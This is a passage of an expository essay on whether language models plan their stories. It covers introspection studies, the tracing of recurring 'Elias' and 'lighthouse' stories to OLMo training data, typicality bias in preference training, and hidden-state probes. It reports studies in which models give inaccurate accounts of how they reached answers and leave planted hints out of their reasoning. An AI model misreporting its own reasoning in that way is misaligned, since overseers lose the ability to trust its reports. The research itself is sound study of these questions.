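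Two models could therefore have identical curves for every story even if only one of them represents the ending early. To tell them apart, researchers have to look for a representation of the ending in the models' hidden states.

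## Asking the model how it wrote the story

An investigator who can't see the hidden states might ask the model when it settled on the ending. Chat models usually give a fluent answer, but it comes from the same next-token process as the story, so someone has to check it. The way to check it depends on the request.

| Request | The answer is correct if | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Explain a finished story | The stated reason really affected the story | Change what the reason refers to, generate many new stories and compare the endings |
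| Predict a story not yet written | The model writes such a story when it gets the prompt in a separate session | Generate many stories and see whether the prediction beats an outsider's guess |
| Write an outline first | The story depends on the outline | Edit the outline and generate stories from both versions |

### Explaining a finished story

In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. The description listed six steps, from brainstorming to revision, and included having "read the poem aloud several times". Gemini could not read anything aloud, and this version did not draft or revise before answering. Other steps could be loosely true. For example, the description mentioned choosing a simple rhyme scheme, and the rhyme in the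 poem's first two lines probably made further couplets more likely. But Comșa and Shanahan think the description was most likely an imitation of how people describe their writing. They count a self-report as introspection only if it is accurate and the internal state it describes helped cause the report.

They contrast the poem with a question about temperature. An older Gemini model, running at a low temperature, correctly estimated that its setting was "relatively low" because its recent responses had been consistent. At a high temperature, the model failed on the same question. They accept the correct answer as a minimal case of introspection, since the setting affected the text and the text affected the answer. It doesn't help much for our purposes, because anyone could have drawn the same conclusion from the same text.

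Researchers can rarely compare a model's explanation of its answer with the computation that produced it. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic did so for a simple sum. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59, and it answered 95. They traced which features (components of the hidden states that tend to respond to one concept) had contributed to the answer. One pathway estimated the size of the sum, combining a number near 36 with a number near 60 to get something near 92. Another used the 6 and the 9 to work out only that the last digit was 5. Together, the two pathways produced 95.

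When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it said it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens. Schools teach addition this way, but the tracing showed the parallel pathways instead. The researchers think the model learned to add in one way and learned to explain addition in another, by imitating explanations in its training data, which talk about carrying the 1. This is one simple example, and such tracing captures only part of the computation, but it shows that a model can give a correct answer with a plausible but wrong account of how it reached it.

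A model's account of how it plotted a story could fail in the same way. Novelists often say that they knew the ending first and planted clues to it, and a model can learn to say so too. Some training data even includes reasoning written after the text it supposedly led to. For *COIG-Writer* (2025), a dataset of Chinese creative writing, annotators reconstructed the decisions that might have led to finished pieces. *Reverse-Engineered Reasoning for Open-Ended Generation* (2025) also works backwards from finished texts, and its instructions forbid the past tense so that the reasoning reads as if it came first. If a model trained on such data explains that it mentioned the low oil to prepare for the failure of Elias's lamp, it may only be describing how the two events fit together, and could have written about the oil without having planned the ending.

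Explanations also tend to follow whatever is already in the text. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, told two open-weight models to choose one of ten options secretly and reply only "DONE". As in the Hangman test, no run could hold its own choice after that reply, and the models' later answers varied across the ten options. When the prompt specified the secret choice, the models assigned that option a probability of about 99.9%. In another version, Shkolnikov had the software draw an option and added it to the conversation. The models then kept to that option about 99% of the time and gave reasons for it. Someone who tells a model to think of an ending, keep it secret and write the opening will probably get a sensible ending and reason on request, but the model may have come up with both only when asked.

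An investigator could test whether an explanation depends on more than the text by replacing the model's ending with a different one, leaving it in the model's own turn, and asking why the model chose it. If the model defends the substitute as readily as its own ending, its explanations probably come from reading the story.

The model might detect the swap, however. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) found that some Claude models could use earlier internal states to tell their own output from text that someone had inserted. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) found that chat models became less certain about the next token after an opening on a topic they would not have chosen. A mismatch can therefore affect the model's computation, but its explanation of a story may not reflect the mismatch.

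Explanations can also be useful without being introspective. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) judges a model's reasoning by whether someone who reads it can predict the model's answer to a changed question. Suppose the model says that the lamp failed because Elias was too old to climb the stairs in time. A reader would predict that a young Elias would save the lamp. If the lamp fails in 80 of 100 new stories about an old keeper and 78 of 100 about a young one, the explanation was wrong. If it fails in only 30 of the stories about a young keeper, the keeper's age matters. But a literary critic could have suggested the same explanation after reading the story, so even a successful explanation doesn't show that the model had special access to how it wrote the story.

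### Predicting a story not yet written

A prediction is easier to score. The investigator asks the model in one session what it will name the hero of its next story, then has it write stories in many other sessions. Because the name varies, it is best to ask for the percentage of stories that will use each name and compare those percentages with the actual counts.

A model may predict its own stories well without any self-knowledge. If it calls its hero Elias in 60% of its stories, anyone who has read a few dozen can guess Elias every time and be right 60% of the time. To show self-knowledge, the model has to predict more accurately than both that guess and another model with the same information.

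In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer about 30,000 questions about their own responses, such as what the second character of the text would be, without writing the response first. On new kinds of prompt, Llama 70B predicted its own responses correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, trained on the same information about Llama, predicted them correctly 31.8% of the time. When the researchers reversed the roles, GPT-4o predicted its own responses correctly 49.4% of the time, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's correctly 36.6% of the time.

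These models are now old, but their failures are relevant to stories. When asked to predict the main character's name in a story they would write, or the length of a response, most models did no better than always guessing the most common answer. Binder and colleagues suspect that models predict by working out the response internally, which they can do for a word but not for a long text. This explains the failure on names less convincingly, since names often appear in the first sentence. The information may also exist in a form that the model doesn't use in its answer. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, found that probes predicted response length far better than the models did.

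Newer tests give conflicting results about how much models know about their own behaviour. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to predict the word at a given position among the first ten words of their response, without special training or written reasoning. Success rates ranged from 38% to 60%. Across four kinds of task, models generally predicted themselves better than other models predicted them. GPT-5.2 could also predict which side of an ethical dilemma it would choose after reasoning at length, and these predictions were closer to its later choices than its immediate answers were. This suggests that a model can anticipate the outcome of a long response, at least when only two outcomes are possible.

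The results are worse for broader patterns of behaviour. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared models' predictions of how often they would behave in certain ways with the measured rates. The correlation was 0.04 when the models saw only an abstract description of the behaviour, 0.19 when they saw a record of their past behaviour, and 0.24 when they saw the exact test questions. A different model, Claude Sonnet 4, reached 0.28 from the same record of past behaviour, so the useful information was in the record and the models had no advantage in predicting their own behaviour.

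An investigator could run the same comparison with stories. The model that wrote them and an outside model would each read 50 of the stories and predict the names and endings in the next 50. If the model that wrote them predicts no better than the outside model, asking it reveals nothing that an outsider couldn't learn by reading the stories.

Models can do poorly even on questions about single sentences. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) compared models' answers about grammar with the probabilities the models assigned to the sentences. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, a model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

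### Reporting a change to the hidden states

Researchers can also test introspection by altering a model's hidden states and asking the model whether it detects a change. Lindsey added a vector representing a concept to the hidden states of Claude models, and the models sometimes detected the addition and named the concept. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 generally did best, but Lindsey calls the ability "highly unreliable and context-dependent".

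Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubted that such models were monitoring their hidden states, because they might only be noticing that something was odd. To separate the two, they added a condition in which the prompt pushed the model towards a concept and nobody touched the hidden states. Four open-weight models often reported an internal change anyway, even after the researchers had explained the difference. (They could not repeat the test on Lindsey's models, which are not available outside Anthropic.)

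Singh and colleagues also re-examined an experiment from *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), in which models saw sentences with labels computed from their own hidden states and learned to predict the labels of new sentences. They found that simple classifiers using only the input predicted the labels just as well. When they chose labels that didn't follow the meaning of the sentences, the models' accuracy dropped to about the level of always guessing the more common label.

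Even a high success rate may not show that a model has broad access to its own computation. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) had OLMo 3 32B read nine sentences, altered its hidden states during one of them and asked it which one. In the best setting the model was right 89.6% of the time, compared with 11.1% for guessing. Accuracy fell to 37.7% when the researchers made the change a few layers later. A probe reached 99.1% in the best setting, and a similar probe reached 37.2% on an untrained network with random weights. The alteration evidently leaves an obvious trace, which a model could report without broader access to its computation. An event in a story need not leave such a trace.

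The most encouraging result for models' explanations of their own decisions comes from an experiment by Plunkett and colleagues, which Singh and colleagues describe. Plunkett and colleagues trained models to give randomly chosen weights to different factors in a decision, then asked the models what the weights were. The models reported the weights accurately, and strong controls made it unlikely that they had inferred them from the input. The models may have been recalling something they had learned about themselves in training rather than observing the decision as they made it, but either ability would be useful to someone studying stories. Researchers could run a similar test by training a model to let the hero's age decide the ending and then asking it what decides the ending.

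### Outlines in the reasoning text

When a model reasons in writing before it tells a story, the reasoning can include an outline. If the outline says that the lamp will fail, the model has planned the ending in text.

A story that matches its outline might have turned out the same without it, so the investigator has to edit the outline to test whether it affects the story. Suppose the lamp fails in 96 of 100 stories written from the original outline, in 45 written without an outline, and in 9 written after the investigator changes the outline so that Elias saves the lamp. The outline then largely determines the ending. If the lamp still failed in 90 stories after the edit, the outline would have little influence. As a control, the investigator can reword the outline without changing its events.

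*Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) distinguishes between two questions, whether the answer depends on the reasoning and whether the reasoning's conclusion depends on its earlier steps. In the Elias story, the investigator could delete the mention of low oil from an early step of the outline, let the model finish the outline, and check whether the lamp still fails in it. Continuation sampling can also show where in the outline the ending became likely.

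Reasoning text may leave out some of what influenced it. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that when researchers planted hints in prompts, models used the hints but mentioned them in only a minority of their reasoning texts. If a system prompt asks for gentle stories, the model might follow it by having Elias rescue the lamp, but never mention the instruction in its outline.

Some providers hide the model's reasoning or show only a summary, so readers can easily mistake a written plan for one in the hidden states. *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026) shows how text that readers can't see may shape a story. The researchers gave models a secret word and told them not to reveal it. With the secret "lighthouse", Claude Opus 4.6 wrote about an old man who climbs a spiral staircase and polishes a great lens. When told to actively hide the word "patience", it wrote about a man who smashes a plate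 and speeds down a highway. Someone who saw only these stories might think the model had developed their themes without written guidance.

Hidden outlines can also distort continuation sampling. If the provider keeps the outline in the model's context, most continuations may reach the same ending, even those sampled from just after the first sentence, and an outside investigator might mistake the written outline for a plan in the hidden states. If the investigator instead pastes the opening into a new session, the model loses the original outline and may write another, so the continuations no longer show what was likely when it wrote the story. A summary can't replace the outline because it may omit the planned ending or word it differently. Anyone looking for plans in hidden states should therefore use an open-weight model and either turn the reasoning off or save all of it.

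## Tracing the default story to the training data

In *ChatGPT tells 20 versions of its prototypical story* (2023), Benzon assumed that the default story was an abstraction over all the stories in ChatGPT's training data. Four months later, in *Pattern, Conceptual Ontology, and the Well-Turned Story*, he wondered why the heroine was so often named Elara. A Google search for the name returned 13 million hits, and he thought its popularity on the web at least partly explained the choice.

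He couldn't check, because OpenAI doesn't publish its training data. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the data for its OLMo 3 models, including the post-training examples, so researchers can compare how often Elara appears in that data and in the models' own stories.

### Eleven words in 20,000 stories

Hamilton and Mimno made this comparison. Their 20,000 stories came from Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and the 7B Think version of OLMo 3. They chose small models to keep costs down, and observed that larger models from the same families write similar stories.

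A language model then extracted the names, settings and professions from every story. A statistical procedure selected the 11 words that stood out as the most common among 663 candidates. These core words are three names (Elias, Mara and Elara), seven professions (keeper, clockmaker, baker, fisherman, librarian, mayor and conductor) and one place, the lighthouse. At least one of them occurs in 88.3% of the stories. "Lighthouse" occurs in 51.2%, "keeper" in 48.1%, "Elias" in 26.5%, "Mara" in 16.7% and "Elara" in 13.1%. More than half of Claude's stories have the same title, "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

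All four models write about lighthouses, but they differ in the names they use most. "Elias" occurs 10,752 times per million words in Gemini's stories and 9 times in Claude's. Nearly all uses of "Mara" come from GPT-5.4-Mini, and most uses of "Elara" come from OLMo. Since OLMo is the only one of the four with public training data, the fairest comparison is between that data and OLMo's stories.

### From novels to post-training data

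Hamilton and Mimno looked for the core words in 2,700 contemporary novels, in OLMo 3's web data and in its post-training data. To find the fiction in the last two, they had a language model label 200,000 passages and trained a small classifier on the labels. In a test, the classifier caught 98% of the fiction, but a quarter of the passages it labelled as fiction were something else, so its story counts are approximate. These are some of the rates per million words:

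| Word | Novels | Web fiction | Post-training fiction | OLMo's stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elara | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 | 6,626 |
| Elias | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 | 893 |
| Mara | 3.9 | 8.7 | 21.7 | 85 |
| lighthouse | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 | 1,959 |
| keeper | 7.2 | 14.7 | 10.0 | 714 |
| librarian | 5.3 | 5.9 | 11.5 | 304 |
| mayor | 28 | 16.1 | 27.4 | 272 |

Only 235 of 272,600 human-written stories from r/WritingPrompts (0.09%) mention a lighthouse. Other texts were bound to contain fewer of the core words, because those words come from the models' stories, but that can't explain gaps this large.

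The table also counts against Benzon's explanation for Elara, at least in OLMo's case. Mara is the most common of the three names in web fiction and Elara the least common, but the order is reversed in both the post-training fiction and OLMo's stories.

Even in the post-training data, the core words are rare. Only 3,053 of the 78,958 stories contain one, or just under 4%. The share rises from stage to stage:

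| Training stage | Stories | With a core word | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | 68,674 | 2,092 | 3.0% |
| Preference alignment | 6,876 | 548 | 8.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 3,408 | 370 | 10.9% |

(The three counts add up to 3,010, slightly fewer than the total in the paper.)

Most of the stories come from WildChat, a public collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT, and from datasets derived from it. Gizmodo's *Why Do Chatbots Keep Telling Stories About Someone Named Elias Thorne* mentions WildChat as a possible source of the pattern. Only about 3% of WildChat's roughly 59,000 stories contain a core word, but that is 1,803 of the 3,053 stories that do. Whether the number of examples or their share of a dataset matters more depends on how each training stage changes the model, which the counts don't show.

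### Why a simple average doesn't fit

If OLMo reproduced the mix of stories in its post-training data, about 4% of its stories would contain a core word. The paper reports this share only for the four models together (88.3%), but OLMo's word rates leave little doubt that its own share is far above 4%.

Hamilton and Mimno suggest that the models may have learned to avoid the other stories in the post-training data. Much of the post-training fiction is fan fiction about Japanese media, video games and American cartoons, and some of it has adult content. A model that avoids copyrighted characters and sex might write about lighthouse keepers because they are safe. But the avoidance would have to be extreme to explain the whole pattern. The 3,053 core stories would make up 88.3% of what remained only if the model ignored all but about 400 of the other 75,905.

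A simpler possibility is that OLMo is just imitating the training examples closest to the prompt. A request for a cartoon crossover names the characters, but a bare request like "Write a story" leaves everything open. Lighthouses could be common in the answers to bare requests even though they are not in the collection as a whole. Hamilton and Mimno's counts don't separate bare requests from detailed ones. Sorting the 78,958 stories by prompt would be an easy way to test this.

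Their results also concern words, while Benzon's assumption was about a kind of story. A model could have abstracted a tale of departure and return from thousands of folktales, even if the heroine's name came from somewhere else. Testing that would require counting plots in the training data.

The higher shares in the later stages also don't prove that those stages caused the pattern. For preference pairs, Hamilton and Mimno counted only the accepted story, but preference alignment works on the difference between the accepted and rejected responses. If both are about Elias, training on the pair should do little to make the model use the name more often. Li and colleagues later described the paper as tracing the recurring names and settings to preference data, but these counts aren't enough to support that claim.

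### How preference training can sharpen a distribution

A story that is rare in the training data can still become the default if training exaggerates small differences in probability. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang and colleagues propose a way for this to happen. They argue that people who rate responses tend to favour familiar text, partly because it is easier to process, and they call this tendency typicality bias. They model the reward for a response *y* to a prompt *x* as

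*r*(*x*, *y*) = *q*(*x*, *y*) + α log π₀(*y* | *x*) + ε(*x*)

Here *q* is the response's true quality, ε is noise, and α is the strength of the bias. π₀ is the probability the model assigned to the response before preference training, and is used to measure how typical the response is.

Preference training raises the average reward but penalises the model for moving too far from π₀. The penalty is a number β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The best possible solution to this problem is proportional to π₀ exp(*r*/β). Putting the reward into it turns the typicality term into an extra power of π₀:

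π(*y* | *x*) ∝ π₀(*y* | *x*)ᵞ exp(*q*(*x*, *y*)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

If several stories are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them, so their new probabilities are the old ones raised to the power γ and rescaled to add up to the same total. Lowering the temperature to 1/γ does the same to the probabilities of single tokens.

Suppose that a model writes a lighthouse story 4% of the time and each of 96 other kinds of story 1% of the time, and that raters consider them all equally good. With γ = 3, the lighthouse story gets a weight of 0.04³, or 0.000064. The others together get 96 × 0.01³, or 0.000096. The lighthouse story's share is therefore 64/160, or 40%. For other values of γ the shares are:

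| γ | Lighthouse story | All 96 others together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 96% |
| 2 | 14% | 86% |
| 3 | 40% | 60% |
| 5 | 91% | 9% |

The lighthouse story only has to be more common than each of its rivals, not all of them combined. Such sharpening never changes the order, so if one kind of fan fiction had started at 6%, it would have stayed ahead of the lighthouse. Typicality bias can therefore explain how the most common story becomes dominant, but not why the lighthouse story started as the most common.

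OLMo's three names fit this pattern surprisingly well. Elara is 2.0 times as common as Elias in the post-training fiction and 7.4 times as common in OLMo's stories, which corresponds to a γ of 2.8. The same calculation for Elias and Mara gives 2.7. But three names are a very small sample, and the other words don't fit the pattern. "Lighthouse" and "keeper" are about equally common in the post-training fiction, but OLMo uses "lighthouse" almost three times as often. "Mayor" is the most common of the seven professions in that fiction but only third in OLMo's stories.

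### How strong is the evidence for typicality bias?

Zhang and colleagues tested for the bias in HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, people usually found the more typical response more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 when the researchers measured typicality with the base model of Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 when they used another base model, GLM 4.5. A response's chance of being preferred rose by 17 to 19 percentage points when its relative typicality increased from one standard deviation below the average to one above it.

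In a second test, five base models assigned a higher probability to the preferred response in 52 to 62% of pairs, depending on the model and dataset, compared with the 50% expected by chance. One of the four datasets used GPT-4's preferences, so not all of these results are evidence of what people prefer.

Typical responses may also be better in ways that a correctness rating misses. A clear, grammatical answer is more probable and more helpful than a muddled one, so α may partly reflect real differences in quality. Neither test examines stories separately, and readers might value surprise in a story.

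The size of the effect is harder to establish than its direction. The formula uses the log-probability of a whole response, but the researchers estimated α from the average log-probability per token. If raters respond to the average, α has to be divided by the number of tokens in the response before it goes into the formula. For a 600-token story and a β of 0.1, γ would then be 1 + 0.57/(0.1 × 600), or about 1.01, which is hardly any sharpening. The measurements therefore don't show that typicality bias is strong enough to turn a 4% story into the default.

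### Asking for a distribution

Zhang and colleagues based a remedy on the same account. Their method, verbalized sampling, prompts the model for five responses and a probability for each. They reasoned that if the most likely single answer to "Tell me a story" is always the same story, asking for several stories with their probabilities might bring out more of what the model learned in pretraining.

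The test of verbalized sampling used 100 story openings, with 30 continuations per opening for each method. The diversity score was one minus the average cosine similarity between the continuations' embeddings, multiplied by 100. It averaged 22.2 for separate requests, 29.6 for plain lists, 34.7 for verbalized sampling, and 38.2 for verbalized sampling when the model first reasoned step by step. On the four-point scale, people rated separate requests and plain lists at about 2.75 each and verbalized sampling at 3.06.

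*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), however, found the method about as good as, or worse than, a plain request for all the answers in one list, though it tested open-ended questions in general, not just stories.

Verbalized sampling shows that a model can write more varied stories than it does by default. But asking for alternatives could increase variety regardless of what made the responses uniform, so the method's success is only weak evidence that typicality bias was the cause.

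### Narrowing before preference training

Stories can lose much of their variety before preference training begins. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compared OLMo 3 7B checkpoints on 15 tasks. In the Think branch, which produced the model that Hamilton and Mimno sampled, instruction tuning removed 62% of the base model's variety in meaning, and preference training removed another 4 percentage points. In the Instruct branch, whose instruction data came from more sources, instruction tuning removed 38% and preference training another 23 points.

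One of the tasks was to write stories from r/WritingPrompts prompts. Among 16 stories per prompt, the effective number of different stories fell from 6.9 for the base model to about 2.6 at the end of both the Think and Instruct branches. A third branch, which went straight to reinforcement learning without instruction tuning or preference training, kept about as much variety as the base model. But the loss of variety came with a gain in quality. An automatic judge preferred the Think and Instruct stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time, and the third branch's only about half the time.

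Karouzos and colleagues suspect that the Think branch lost variety because its instruction data was narrow, coming from just two other models. Their comparison can't confirm this, because the branches differ in several ways and the Instruct branch starts from a Think checkpoint. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that instruction tuning can increase or reduce a model's variety, depending on the model and the dataset.

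Training on other models' writing could also spread particular characters. *The Ghost Couple* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) describes several models that had learned from Claude's writing. Dr Elena Rodriguez, then Claude's default fictional expert, appeared in their output on five unrelated subjects. In 404 Media's *Chatbots Keep Telling Stories About Lighthouse Man Elias Thorne*, Hamilton offers a similar explanation for the lighthouse keepers, comparing models to a big family tree because developers train them on text from other companies' models. This could explain why four organisations' models all write about lighthouses, but it doesn't explain how the first model came to write about them.

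Post-training also makes the stories calmer. When Li and colleagues had the OLMo 32B base model continue stories from *The New Yorker*, about 47% of its sentences expressed conflict, compared with 20% in the originals. After full post-training, the share fell to 7.5%. The model therefore doesn't seem to have copied the default story's calm from the web. Expressions of sadness changed comparatively little after instruction tuning, so the drop in conflict may not explain why Benzon found no sad stories.

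### What would establish the cause

The easiest next step would be to give Hamilton and Mimno's five prompts to each OLMo checkpoint and count the core words. If the name Elara became common during instruction tuning, the preference data could at most have made it more common. *The Last Fingerprint* (Freeburg, 2026) made this kind of comparison for the em dash. The base model of Llama 3.1 8B used 0.49 per 1,000 words, and the chat version used none. Comparing checkpoints shows the stage at which a habit appears or disappears, but not which of the thousands of examples in that stage were responsible.

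A developer with access to the whole training process can get closer to the source of a habit. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins in its metaphors. An optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. OpenAI compared responses to the same tasks with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin", and found that the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the responses with those words in 76.2% of the datasets examined. During training, mentions rose at nearly the same relative rate with and without the Nerdy prompt, although the reward applied only with it.

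OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training, and the post gives no results for a model trained without the reward. The case still matters for tracing Elias, because a habit can spread from the tasks where training rewarded it to other tasks. The lighthouse may therefore come partly from training examples that aren't stories.

Influence functions can help find the training examples responsible for an output. They estimate, without retraining, how a model's prediction would change if one example were missing. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) checked these estimates on two text classification tasks. As expected, removing the most influential examples lowered the model's confidence in its predictions. But *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual'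 Predictions* (2022) reports that existing influence methods had failed to trace language models' factual statements reliably to their sources. Stories may be even harder to trace, because hundreds of similar examples could each contribute a little, so removing any one would change almost nothing.

The most direct test is to retrain OLMo from its base model without the 3,053 core stories, and to retrain it again without 3,053 other stories as a control. Several runs of each would show how much the results vary by chance. If the lighthouse disappeared from the model's stories only in the first set of runs, the core stories would be a cause. If another stock character replaced Elias or Elara, the core stories would explain why the model used those two but not why it tends to reuse a character at all.

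A variant would keep all the stories but replace "Elara" with a rare name throughout the post-training data. If the model trained on this data used the rare name most often, that would show that the data determine the name, since only the name had changed. No published study appears to have tried either experiment or estimated how much the lighthouse stories influence a model's default.

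## Reading upcoming events from the model's hidden states

Researchers save a model's hidden states and train probes on them to find out whether those states already indicate what will happen later in a particular story. For example, a probe could test whether the hidden states one paragraph into a story about a lighthouse keeper indicate what will happen to the lamp. We can't learn that from the training data, though the data may explain why the model so often writes about lighthouse keepers.

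### Training and testing a probe

For the story of Elias, the procedure would have four steps:

1. Have the model write several hundred stories about him, and save the hidden state at the same point in each, such as the last token of the first paragraph.
2. Read the finished stories and label each one 1 if the lamp fails and 0 if it doesn't.
3. Fit the probe on some of the stories, so that it gives high scores to the hidden states from stories labelled 1.
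4. Test it on the remaining stories.

The usual probe is a logistic regression. It multiplies each number in the hidden state **x** by a weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability:

*P*(lamp fails) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(**w** · **x** + *b*)))

Fitting means finding the weights **w** and the constant *b* that make the labels of the training stories most probable. Because a hidden state contains thousands of numbers, some will match a few hundred labels by chance, so researchers usually add a penalty for large weights. Some researchers use a small neural network as the probe instead. It can find information that a weighted sum would miss, but it can also do more of the computation that the probe is meant to detect in the language model.

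If researchers save several hidden states per story, those states must all go into the same group, or the probe could score well by identifying the story. Choosing the best layer can also inflate the score, because a model with 64 layers allows 64 probes and the highest score will be partly due to luck. Careful researchers therefore choose the layer using a third group of stories and keep the test stories for the final score.

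Even a perfect probe will often be wrong, because the ending depends on chance. If the lamp fails in 43% of the continuations from the saved point, the best possible guess is right 57% of the time. At most, a probe can recover the probability of each ending. Greedy decoding removes this limit because it always produces the same continuation from a given point.

### What a probe has to beat

A probe's predictions, like a model's predictions about its own stories, have to be more accurate than always giving the most common answer. The probe should also be more accurate on its real task than on a control task. Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced this check in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* for probes that identify parts of speech. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared, and trained the same kind of probe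 to predict these labels. Because the labels were random, the probe could only memorise them. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the real accuracy and the control accuracy the probe's selectivity.

A linear probe trained on hidden states from ELMo, an early language model, identified parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy and the random labels with 71.2%, for a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network did about as well on parts of speech (97.3%) but reached 92.8% on the random labels, for a selectivity of 4.5. Because the network could learn even random labels for most words, its high accuracy on parts of speech is weak evidence about ELMo. Barez and colleagues warn that when selectivity is low, we can't tell whether the probe has relied on irrelevant patterns.

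A control for stories has to address a different shortcut, position. Reunions tend to come late, so a probe could predict one from how far along the story is. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) addresses the same problem in written reasoning, where the property of interest was more common at earlier positions. One of its controls shuffles the labels among hidden states from the same position, which leaves position as the only clue. All 50 of its main probes beat that control.

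The hardest comparison for a probe is with a predictor given only the text so far, because the model computes its hidden states from that text alone. If Elias has just noticed that the oil is low, any reader can guess that the lamp may fail. A probe that does no better than the text-only predictor may only have detected the mention of oil. If the probe does better, the model has already carried out part of the computation that leads from the text to what comes next.

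When a probe predicts an upcoming event better than a text-only predictor does, how much this shows depends on how good the text-only predictor is. The best one would have the model continue the text many times and count how often each ending occurs. No probe could beat that, so any text-only predictor that a probe does beat must be weaker.

### Which animal comes next

Dong and colleagues, whose probes predicted response length better than the models did, ran a similar test on stories. They gave models the first sentence of a short story and asked for one more sentence introducing a new animal. After a sentence about a car named Dependable, for example, one model added a chatty parrot. For each model, the researchers kept an equal number of replies for each of the four most common animals, and dropped any reply in which the animal appeared in the first two words.

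Dong and colleagues tested eight models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, using small neural networks as probes. The probes predicted the animal well above the 25% expected from guessing, even when the training and test sentences came from different story collections. They conclude that a model plans at least part of its response as soon as it has read the prompt.

The animal result covers a short distance, because the whole reply is one sentence. The software always took the most likely token, so the prompt alone determined the animal. The researchers acknowledge that sampling would complicate this, and suggest training probes to predict the distribution of outcomes. More seriously, they compared the probes only with guessing. If the first sentence mentions a pond, a duck becomes more likely, and a probe could learn that association from how the hidden states represent "pond".

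Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, object to calling this planning. A probe could predict far-off outputs of a program that prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, though the program plans nothing. Probes can also find information that a model never uses. Hanna and Ameisen therefore use the term "latent planning" only when an internal representation both causes a later word and shapes the text leading up to it.

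They repeated the animal experiment with Llama 3 8B, one of the models from the original study, and with the Qwen3 family. The probe results largely held up. Probes on Llama had F1 scores (where 1 is perfect) between 0.6 and 0.7 in nearly every layer. Probes on two of the Qwen models came close to 0.6, but those on the others stayed below 0.5.

Hanna and Ameisen then tested whether the models used the information the probes had found. They paired each prompt with another that had led to a different animal, and replaced the hidden states at the first prompt's last token, in every layer, with those from the second. If these states determined the animal, the model should have switched to the second prompt's animal. Each model did so in fewer than 10% of cases, and usually the animal didn't change. The words before the animal were also generic, as in "a small, curious fox", where "small" and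 "curious" could describe many other animals.

The model's choice of animal could still depend on other hidden states. The replacement left those at the earlier tokens intact, so the model could have worked out the animal again from the original sentence. Hanna and Ameisen also note that several representations might jointly determine the choice. But the hidden states that the probes read at the end of the prompt seem to have had little influence on the choice, so the probes' success is poor evidence of a plan there.

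### What the next paragraph will be about

A probe with four possible answers can only distinguish outcomes its designers chose in advance. In *Parascopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) tried to recover the whole next paragraph from the hidden states at a single paragraph break. They used Llama 3.2 3B, which wrote articles and other pieces on request.

One of their methods inserts the saved hidden states into a fresh copy of the model that has no other text, and lets it write. The other trains a linear map from the hidden states to the vector that a separate program uses to represent a paragraph, and that program then turns the vector back into text. The researchers compared each result with the paragraph the model had originally written:

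| What the new paragraph is based on | Average cosine similarity to the original |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.20 |
| Hidden states inserted into a fresh copy | 0.43 |
| The first five tokens of the original | 0.50 |
| Hidden states through the trained map | 0.55 |
| All the earlier text | 0.82 |

By this measure, the hidden states at the break are about as informative as the next five tokens. The information is mostly about the subject. With the trained map, 76% of the paragraphs were at least in a related field, but only 3% shared details along with some supporting facts. When the team tried to recover an outline of the whole piece from the hidden states just after the prompt, they often got the subject roughly right but seldom the details.

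The lowest baseline is given no text, so beating it doesn't show that the model had anticipated the paragraph. The hidden states may encode only the current subject, and an article about bridges will probably continue to be about bridges.

A second experiment avoids this problem by having Gemma 2 9B write pairs of paragraphs on unrelated topics, such as blockchain and ancient Mayan architecture. The researchers took hidden states from around the break between the paragraphs and used them to generate text in a fresh copy of the model. Over 20 pairs of topics, the generated text's average similarity to the second paragraph was 0.12 for states from before the break, 0.48 for those at the break and 0.65 for those after it. The model seems to have brought in the new topic when it was needed.

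This fits the idea of a writer that makes decisions late, but the method is biased towards that result. A model given hidden states from the middle of a sentence will tend to finish the sentence, even if those states also contain information about the next topic. Pochinkov and colleagues caution that failing to decode a plan doesn't rule one out.

### Events in 2,000 stories

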